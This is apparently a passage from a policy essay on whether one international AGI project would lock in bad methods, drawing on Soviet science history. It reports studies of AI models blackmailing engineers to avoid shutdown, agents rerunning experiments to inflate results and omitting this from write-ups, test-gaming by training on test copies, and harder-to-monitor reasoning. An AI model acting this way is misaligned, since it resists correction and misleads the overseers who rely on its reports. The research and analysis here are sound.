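| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Yes, for members above 10²⁷ FLOP without approval; other countries face trade penalties | One or more companies | Mainly the contractors, within limits set by members | New rules due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever is first |
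| CERN for AI (Brundage) | Undecided | Many at first, later concentrating on one or a few systems | The partners jointly | No end date; Brundage asks how to wind it down |
| CERN for AI (CFG) | No | Many parallel programmes | Programme Directors, after expert review | Each programme ends after 5–7 years; the institution continues |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Yes, above about 10²⁴ FLOP | One facility, or fewer than ten laboratories | MAGIC, or each laboratory in the looser version | No end date |
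| Network of laboratories (Bengio) | Not part of the proposal | Several independent laboratories | Each laboratory | No end date |
| Halt treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Yes, above 10²⁴ FLOP, along with some research | None at first; possibly one project later | Inspectors allow only approved methods in medium-sized runs | When agreed safety conditions are met |

Only MacAskill's plan, MAGIC and the halt treaty would clearly create a central authority over frontier AI, though MacAskill's plan would not bind a country willing to lose AI-related trade. Brundage's project would become a central authority if its members outlawed competitors.

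### The political situation in December 2026

Governments are still a long way from any of these arrangements. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a widespread belief in the United States that it is racing China to build AGI. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a national programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to join such a race.

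The United States and China nevertheless held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), while President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails. Later that month they agreed to continue exchanging views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

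On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text contains no deadlines or common risk limits. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

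None of these initiatives creates a joint development project or stops anyone from training a frontier model. MacAskill wrote his plan partly in case some event suddenly changes political opinion and leaders rush to set up a project, with little time to argue over its voting rules or end date. The countries that founded Intelsat also chose to start quickly, under interim agreements that took them almost nine years to replace.

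## Three views of what the Soviet cases mean for such a project

Writers on AI policy disagree about whether a single project could recover from a bad choice. Critics of centralisation expect it to settle early on one way of building AI and aligning it (making it pursue the goals people intend), and to leave nobody outside who could show the choice was wrong. Supporters expect its member governments to check one another, and think ending the AI race would be worth the risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2025) thinks the number of projects hardly matters while nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

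Few of these writers mention Lysenko or Soviet computers, so what their arguments imply about the two cases is mostly a matter of inference.

### The case against a legal monopoly

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the fullest comparison of one project with several. It concludes that merging Western AGI development into one project would probably do more harm than good, but calls this conclusion very uncertain. Its main objection is that a single project would have too much power, and it says little about whether such a project would choose bad methods.

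Much of their reasoning applies to methods as well. Rival developers have the skill to recognise a dangerous or dishonest system and a motive to expose it. They may also publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, or build safer systems because customers want them. Forethought is unsure whether this "race to the top" outweighs the pressure to cut corners. A single project could publish its risk analyses and accept limits on its authority, but it could later abandon those policies, whereas a company has to keep up with its competitors to survive.

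Soviet genetics lost its outside judges in 1948, when the ban reached the Academy of Sciences. A legal monopoly on frontier training could have a similar but milder effect, even if no one were imprisoned. Outside scientists could still publish criticism, but they could not train a rival model at full scale to show that another method worked better.

Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, gives a scientist's reasons for wanting several laboratories. He thinks research goes best when groups pursue different approaches independently and share what they learn, with a little rivalry between them. He also wants the laboratories to have systems of similar power, so that an AI that escaped human control at one of them would face other AIs at least as capable.

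Bengio distrusts authoritarian governments for a related reason. He compares a dictator to a machine-learning system trained by maximum likelihood, which settles on the one explanation that best fits its data. He sees democratic decisions as more like Bayesian learning, which keeps several explanations and weighs each by its plausibility. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, he adds that totalitarian regimes lack good ways to correct themselves and might let a dangerous AI emerge by accident.

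Stalin's reply to Lysenko's bad wheat harvest fits this description well, though Bengio discusses neither man. The choice of IBM's architecture fits it less well, because Soviet officials considered several foreign and domestic designs. Bengio's plan could also produce a shared mistake. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards for every laboratory, so all of them would have to follow those standards even if they rested on a wrong idea of what makes AI safe.

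Bengio already runs the kind of outside research that a monopoly might restrict. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Bengio (2026) reports in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero therefore has patrons and a budget of its own, as the geneticists in the physics institutes did after 1956. But Canada and Germany would be founding members of MacAskill's project. Under his treaty, LawZero would need the project's approval for any training run above the limit, so it might develop a promising method and never be able to test it at scale.

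A reader of Forethought's analysis made the most direct Soviet comparison, predicting that a single Western project would fail for the same reasons as the Soviet planned economy: poor allocation of resources, a lack of competition and inflexible planning. This prediction is too sweeping, because the same economy produced an atomic bomb and the first satellite.

### The case for one project despite the risk

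MacAskill lists drawbacks to such a project in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, but writes that most of the gains come from its having a monopoly, in law or in practice, and from its making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

The monopoly would let developers pause without a less careful competitor overtaking them. Governments race too, and Rendall and colleagues warn that trying to reach AGI first could weaken safety practices and the rules that govern them. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, which its author calls a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that separate developers may find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

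A purely Western project might not end the race. Western developers could pool their chips to gain a bigger lead over China and more time to pause later. But Forethought points out that China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the Western project's model weights. A project that included China would avoid much of this problem, which is a reason to make it international.

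Supporters can also argue that the Soviet cases apply poorly to an international project. Unlike the Party, which answered to no other government, the project would answer to several, so a researcher whose method the leadership had rejected could seek support from another member country. Democratic members would not imprison anyone for preferring a different algorithm, so scientists would have less reason to pretend to agree.

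CERN offers some support for this. According to Chatham House, CERN's founding convention gives it legal immunities and direct contributions from governments, which leave it better protected from political pressure than any national laboratory. No Soviet institute had such protection. But CERN has no monopoly, and physicists can build accelerators elsewhere. A project with both a monopoly and the same protection would be harder to correct when its own scientists were wrong.

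An international project can have several members and still lack real checks. Six governments ran the Unified System, but a Soviet official always chaired the commission in charge. Poland influenced the design most when its engineers ignored the joint plan and built the ES-1032. Members of an AI project would probably need their own experts as well as votes to challenge its technical choices.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the project have its own specialised auditors and a team that estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. This team would be separate from the people who manage the risks. The Soviet computer programme had no such separation, because Dorodnitsyn's commission reviewed a design based on its own recommendation.

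### Every project as another chance of disaster

One reply to Forethought's analysis makes a different argument for a single project. It compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both safe and catastrophic balls, with each additional project adding a draw. If each draw has an independent 5 percent chance of catastrophe, five projects carry a total risk of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, compared with 5 percent for one project.

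The reply treats theft in the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, that hackers have a 50 percent chance of stealing a single project's model. With three projects, they might have to divide their efforts, which could cut their chance of success against each to 33 percent. But their chance of stealing at least one model would rise to about 70 percent.

The argument assumes that one bad system can do more harm than several good ones can prevent. This resembles Sah and Stiglitz's result that adding a second patron does more harm than good when bad projects cause large enough losses.

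But the number of organisations is a poor measure of how many separate risks are being taken. If five companies use the same training method, their models may share the same flaw, and their combined risk would be closer to that of one company. A single project that trained five generations of models could also take five separate risks. The better argument for a monopoly is that one authority could decide to stop training new models.

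A Forethought author answered that a single responsible developer could also rescue the others, either by finding a way to align AI and sharing it or by producing strong experimental evidence that standard training creates systems that seek power. The author would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The single project would carry a 60 percent chance that the only AGI was misaligned, while the five would certainly produce some misaligned systems but also two aligned ones to help contain them.

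This reply works only if the aligned systems can mount a defence, which Bengio's network of laboratories also depends on. The same author expects having several developers to be better on balance over the next few years, but thinks this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world.

### Slower AI and slower safety research

Lock-in could affect both capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, and safety research, which tries to keep them under human control. A project stuck with an inferior way of making AI more capable would slow AI progress, which some supporters of centralisation would welcome.

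Another reply to Forethought said the analysis had missed the most important consideration, this slowdown. The discussion turned to nuclear fusion, which many teams were studying in the 1960s. Supporters of the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot gas with magnets, argued for building one very large device instead of many small ones. By this account, they won most government funding for about half a century, and there may be much better designs that nobody has discovered. Another reader thought it more likely that fusion research became centralised because fusion was hard.

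The fusion story is closer to the copying of IBM than to Lysenkoism, because the tokamak was a serious design and its supporters had good reasons for choosing it. Critics of centralisation would call the result a warning, but someone who fears rapid progress in AI could see it as a reason to centralise. If a monopoly delayed superintelligence by as many years as Ryad lagged behind IBM, many of its supporters might be pleased. But the delay would protect people only if no outside developer carried on at full speed the way IBM did.

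Delay is also useful only if people use the time well. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* defends restraint because it gives alignment researchers more time, without which humanity would, in some realistic scenarios, lose control or die out. If the project had committed to a mistaken alignment method, it would spend the extra years on the wrong work. Nobody in this debate wants that kind of lock-in. One Forethought author objects to slowing AI through bureaucracy partly because a less competent project would also be worse at choosing which safety work to do.

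The Soviet ban on genetics held back the researchers best able to show that Lysenko was wrong.

An AI project might find the separation difficult as well. Bengio notes that technical safeguards depend on predicting harm, and that better predictions require more capable AI. A rule that blocked all capabilities research would therefore block some safety research. Locking in a method would not necessarily slow capabilities, either. A project might keep today's methods because they go on producing more capable models, even as evidence grows that nobody can control those models. Safety researchers would then have to work with whatever systems the project built.

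One partial remedy is to centralise the building of AI but let outsiders evaluate it. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, called for developers to demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy. Chatham House suggests that a joint institution could help researchers test and compare advanced models more thoroughly than any one laboratory could. Outsiders able to test the models could find flaws in the project's alignment method. They could not prove that a different method worked at full scale, so critics of a monopoly would still have reason to worry.

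### The case against building it at all

In September 2025 MIRI considered a single project under tight international controls, with all other frontier development banned. It concluded that by far the most likely outcome was that everyone would die.

*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* gives the reasons. It appears on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute. Their main reason is technical. An international team cannot align a superintelligence if nobody knows how, just as a group of alchemists could not turn lead into gold by cooperating. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their goals by hand, so a system can learn goals that nobody intended.

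Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the managers would keep refusing dangerous research. The managers might have to reject thousands of proposals over several decades, while scientists promised great wealth and a cure for cancer. Some managers would think their job was to approve research, and others would not want to look obstructive.

If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies compares this with the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, both in 1986. Operators at Chernobyl had attempted versions of their safety test in 1982, 1984 and 1985, and NASA had put off Challenger's launch three times in quick succession. In each case, the site argues, people went ahead because another delay would have been embarrassing.

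Two accidents chosen because they ended badly cannot show how often managers resist pressure to continue, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they are less confident about institutions than about AI. But one accident was Soviet and the other American, which suggests that reluctance to stop is not limited to dictatorships. The accidents also suggest a motive, fear of embarrassment, that Qian and Xu's model of failing projects leaves out.

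If this view is right, the Soviet cases are a poor guide to the main danger. Soviet biologists had a better theory available, and the Party banned it. If no existing method can align a superintelligence, there is no correct school of AI research for a refuge to protect, and having more developers would only add places where a catastrophe could begin. Extinction would also be permanent, whereas Soviet genetics recovered, partly because biologists abroad had continued the work.

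Variety might still matter for finding a safety method that works. Many small teams could study theory or experiment on weak models while governments prevented anyone from building a superintelligence. So the argument against several frontier projects does not imply that there should be only one approach to safety.

Most experts are less certain of disaster than MIRI is. Bengio cites a survey of nearly 3,000 machine-learning researchers in which 38 to 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. He agrees that nobody can yet guarantee that a superintelligence would be safe, but he wants more laboratories working on the problem. Even someone who put the risk at only 10 percent could reasonably support a halt if it would work.

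Yudkowsky and Soares agree with supporters of a single project that it would require a ban everywhere else, but they would ban the project too. They want smarter-than-human AI in the long run, but would first invest in making adult humans more intelligent. MIRI (2026) repeated in May that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, whoever did it.

Scher and colleagues propose a detailed version of this policy in their halt treaty. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but they admit that new AI methods could weaken it and that the political will for it does not exist.

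A worldwide halt would lock in a limit on capabilities, but the treaty's research bans could also unintentionally restrict safety research, including some of the work on predicting harm that Bengio thinks safeguards need. The halt would therefore need a way to reconsider its list of banned topics, for much the same reason that a single project would need a way to reconsider its methods.

Other proposals also put limits on AI development ahead of a joint laboratory. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that governments should first agree on red lines that AI developers must never cross, then create an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and supports inspections.

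In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, they do this through a verified deal and spend the decade cautiously solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the arrangement reversible.

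## The points on which the comparison turns

Whether a single project would stay reversible depends on its rules and on some facts about AI research that governments could check before signing anything, such as how much variety there is to lose. If competing companies already build AI in much the same way, merging them loses less than banning genetics did.

### How alike the companies already are

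Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe how AI research narrowed to a single approach without anyone banning the others. Until the late 1980s researchers had many theories of how to make a machine think, and American government funders gave them large grants with little oversight. When the results disappointed, the government steered the field towards benchmarks, standard tests that score a program's accuracy on a set of examples. Benchmarks made progress easy to see but did not measure other qualities, such as whether anyone could explain how the program worked. After 2012 deep learning took over and other lines of research shrank, because deep learning gained the most from larger datasets and faster chips, which big technology companies could supply.

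Having many funders therefore does not guarantee many approaches. But this history stops in 2021, so it doesn't show how similar the leading companies' methods are now. The companies may well differ more in how they align models than in how they make them capable. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values a developer wants, before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could still end up with different values, depending on the documents used in the earlier training. Companies that write their own documents may therefore be running different experiments even if the rest of their training is the same.

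An auditor with confidential access to each company's training methods could list the alignment methods that only one company uses. A very short list would weaken the case against a merger.

### What outsiders could still test

Deep learning once had few supporters. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a network they had trained on two consumer graphics cards. They could test their idea at full scale without anyone's permission. Under a ban on frontier training, even a well-funded refuge such as LawZero could not run such a test on a method whose benefits appear only in a very large model.

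Outsiders could still do a lot of useful work on small models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each experiment trained a model for about half an hour on one Nvidia H200 chip, which does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. An experiment therefore used about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly one 500-millionth of the 10²⁷ limit in MacAskill's treaty. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

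Developers usually increase the training data along with the size of the model, so the computing power needed for training grows roughly with the square of the size. A model 4.7 times larger therefore needs about 22 times the computing power. If MAGIC limited outsiders to 10²⁴ FLOP while using 10²⁷ for its own models, the thousandfold gap would let it train a model about 32 times larger.

Some problems may barely appear in small models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Studying how to oversee such a model requires access to one.

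The project would also decide how large outsiders' models could be. Forethought's draft treaty lets it change the 10²⁷ limit as it learns more about AI and as algorithms improve. There are good safety reasons to lower the limit over time, but the project would have this power over its rivals even if its own method were in doubt.

A separate body could set the limit instead and give outside teams a fixed share of the project's chips. With a tenth of the chips for the same length of time, an outside team could train a model about a third the size of the project's own. That gap is within the range Chen and colleagues tested.

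How much this matters depends on whether the results of small experiments hold in large ones. Companies could check by ranking several alignment methods on small models, then seeing whether the ranking holds on models trained with a thousand times the computing power. If it does, universities could be a real refuge even under a strict ban.

### Failures that stay hidden

A test explosion showed whether the Soviet bomb worked, whereas Lysenko could report a success before anyone had run a proper trial. AI has both kinds of result. Developers find out the same day if a model cannot write working code, but a badly aligned model may pass every test and misbehave later in a situation nobody thought to test.

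In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attempt to train this behavior out of older Claude models. It measures how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, on average, in three such dilemmas.

| Extra training | Amount (million tokens) | Misbehaviour |
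|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also gives its ethical reasons | about 30 | about 3% |
| More of those reasoned examples | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1% |

Training on close copies of the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky, because the developers lose a warning sign while the underlying problem remains. Training on advice to users, which looked nothing like the test, produced the best overall result on a broader assessment. Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, also helped. Together with stories about well-behaved AIs, they cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment.

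A project that judged its methods only by the blackmail test could have chosen the wrong one despite excellent results on that test. The Soviet "practice criterion" has this weakness even when everyone measures honestly.

Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why some of their methods work. They experimented mainly on small and medium-sized models, have no systematic evidence about larger ones, and think other companies might get different results. Seven months later Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both can be right, because a few methods may generalise well even if most do not. But nobody yet has a theory that reliably predicts which methods will.

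Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is more pessimistic. It argues that character training has not fixed misbehaviour on tasks that are hard to check, and attributes this misbehaviour to training that rewards AI systems for appearing to succeed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) says he thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones. So researchers disagree even about how well the present methods work.

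One source of feedback is also getting weaker. Developers can catch some problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

A joint project could improve its feedback by having outside examiners write tests hidden from the developers and replace any that leak. It could also wait to adopt an alignment method until a second laboratory, with different models and training systems, had reproduced the result, but a monopoly with one contractor would have no second laboratory.

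To find out whether anyone understands alignment well enough to choose a single method, researchers could write down how they expect a method to affect behaviour in unfamiliar situations, then check those predictions on the next two generations of models. If the predictions keep failing, it is too early to make every developer use the same method.

### Who can reopen a decision

The commission that recommended IBM's architecture also judged the project built on its recommendation. Members of an AI project could end up in the same position. Under Forethought's plan, they would vote on which company to hire and on limits to the values it may give the AI, and would later decide whether those choices had failed.

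A sunset clause, which ends an arrangement on a set date, at least forces the parties to reconsider it. Finke points out that a fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, for example, ran for 15 years, after which the parties could extend it by five. But the date may have little to do with how dangerous AI is by then. Developers who expect the restrictions to lapse can prepare to race as soon as they do, and people who benefit from the restrictions, including a project's own staff and contractors, may fight to keep them after they stop being useful.

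Finke proposes that a new organisation draft the conditions for relaxing the limits and that governments decide whether to accept them. He would also let a country withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Four months is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The right to leave would be much less useful in a joint project than in the halt he has in mind, because a country would also need a team that knows how to do something different. Building that team could easily take longer than building the data centre.

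Forethought's draft requires permanent rules by a deadline but does not specify what happens if members fail to agree on them. A better clause would end the monopoly unless members voted to renew it. That could restart a race at a bad moment, so ending the monopoly might only mean allowing a second licensed developer, with the other safety rules still in place.

Outside reviewers could intervene before a sunset clause takes effect. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which is about a purely American project, proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to refuse a large training run or the internal use of a new model. Employees who disagreed with a safety decision could take the dispute to a panel modelled on one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. At the commission, three reviewers, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, hear the case. A representative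 can speak for the employee, who stays anonymous and can appeal.

The report proposes recruiting board members from independent groups such as METR, which evaluates AI models, because many company experts might already be working for the project. But the longer a monopoly lasted, the fewer outsiders would have recent experience with frontier models.

Reviewers can reject a method, but they cannot show that another one works. CERN deals with this by having separate teams for the two general-purpose detectors at its Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS. The teams designed their detectors around different magnets, and each team analyses its own data. On 4 July 2012 both announced a new particle of about the same mass, now known as the Higgs boson. Each calculated that chance alone would produce such a strong signal only a few times in ten million.

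Having two detectors does not prevent every error, and both depend on the same collider. In December 2015 both groups reported hints of another, heavier particle, but the hints disappeared when the groups collected more data the following year. Still, neither group could have defended a false discovery for long while the other failed to reproduce it.

An AI project could likewise share its data centres and security between two teams with separate leaders, budgets and alignment methods. MacAskill wants training runs three to ten times larger than usual, so if two teams split the computing power equally, each would still have 1.5 to 5 times the usual amount. The harder problem is that alignment researchers have not agreed on what counts as success, whereas physicists had done so before they looked for the Higgs.

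Members could test the review panel before relying on it by submitting a safety argument with a deliberate flaw and seeing whether the panel catches the flaw and stops the work. If the panel approves the argument, the project has no working way to reopen a decision, even if its treaty provides for one.

### Where a veto helps

A project might need several funders at one stage and several vetoes at another. In the approval model, two patrons worked best when the loss from a bad idea was less than about 1.31 times the gain from a good one, and a double veto worked best when the loss was greater than that. A failed experiment on one chip does almost no harm, but an AI system that escapes human control could do enormous harm.

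The two rules can work together. Suppose either of two funders can pay to test an idea, but two new reviewers must both approve its use. Suppose also that half of all ideas are good and the funders are as reliable as before. If the test is informative, each reviewer might approve 90 percent of the good ideas and only 5 percent of the bad. If it is uninformative, the reviewers do no better than the funders. The funders and reviewers all make their mistakes independently, and the values exclude the cost of testing.

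| Arrangement | Good ideas used | Bad ideas used | Average value if a bad idea costs 3 | Cost of a bad idea at which the value falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double veto, no test | 49% | 4% | 0.185 | 12 |
| Informative test, then double veto | 74% | 0.09% | 0.367 | 819 |
| Uninformative test, then double veto | 45% | 1.4% | 0.201 | 31 |

An informative test roughly doubles the average value, but an uninformative one adds almost nothing. If the possible loss is large enough, even the double veto does more harm than good, and the best policy is to approve nothing. MIRI's position is close to this, since it assumes an unlimited loss and tests that cannot be trusted. Its critics have to show that the loss is smaller or the tests are better.

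The Soviet government got the order wrong in 1931, when it sent vernalization to the farms before anyone had tested it properly.

In AI, though, a test can do harm. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that thieves could steal a model that only its developers use, and that a powerful enough model might escape during training. Lindsey lists cyber exploits against real people and systems among recent cases of unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems. The line between testing and use therefore has to depend on how capable a model is and what it can reach, not just on whether the public can use it.

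A sensible rule would let any team run small, isolated experiments but require votes before starting a large training run, using a model internally, or giving it new permissions. Forethought's plan requires the same two-thirds vote to hire a company as to deploy a model. Members could instead let any three of the nine founders fund another contractor, while keeping the two-thirds vote for deployment.

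A shared record of accidents, listing the size of each model and the systems it could reach, would help governments see which experiments had never caused harm outside the laboratory. They could leave those to individual teams.

### Many AI researchers, perhaps with the same faults

A central funder tends to back few projects at a time because each one is expensive. If AI agents can do a research team's work for the price of the computing power, one project could try hundreds of approaches, and merging the companies would lose much less.

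The evidence so far is mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the original technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the original's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after allowing for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

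Both agents also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results, yet Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. People therefore had to check everything. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but did not match it.

The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments did much better. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and starting the agents from human ideas did not improve the results. But those agents were working on known problems with public benchmarks, so they could tell at once whether a change had helped. Inventing a new technique is harder, and Redwood Research says current AIs seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check. Much of alignment research is that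 hard to check. A project that relied on agents might therefore explore hundreds of ways to improve a score but very few ways to test whether the score is meaningful.

This could change quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities needed for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) finds that none of six models did Epoch AI's own work tasks to the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

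Even excellent agents may all make the same mistakes, so the variety they add depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If *n* researchers judge a method and their errors have a correlation of *r*, their average judgement is about as reliable as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent researchers. With a correlation of 0.2, ten agents are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, a thousand are equivalent to just under five, and no number of agents is equivalent to more than five.

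Using models from several companies might lower the correlation, but perhaps not by much. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition network as fast as possible. Every run of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 settled on the same minor change, shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. They had started from the same code, which may explain the similarity. The later Claude Fable introduced new ideas. In Epoch's test, agents from two companies also inflated their results in the same way.

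The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme benefited from a second team mainly because that team had not seen the stolen American design. An AI project could do something similar by hiding its preferred method from some of its agents, and by giving human researchers the time and chips to repeat surprising results. It would also need to keep several separately trained families of models. Competing companies produce these without being asked, but a monopoly with one contractor would have to fund them deliberately, and they would be easy to cut from the budget.

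Researchers could extend Epoch's test to measure how much the errors overlap. They would give the same unfamiliar problems to copies of one model, to models from different companies, and to people, then count how often the members of each group made the same mistake. If agents from different companies made the same mistakes about as often as copies of one model, the project would still need human rivals, however many agents it ran.
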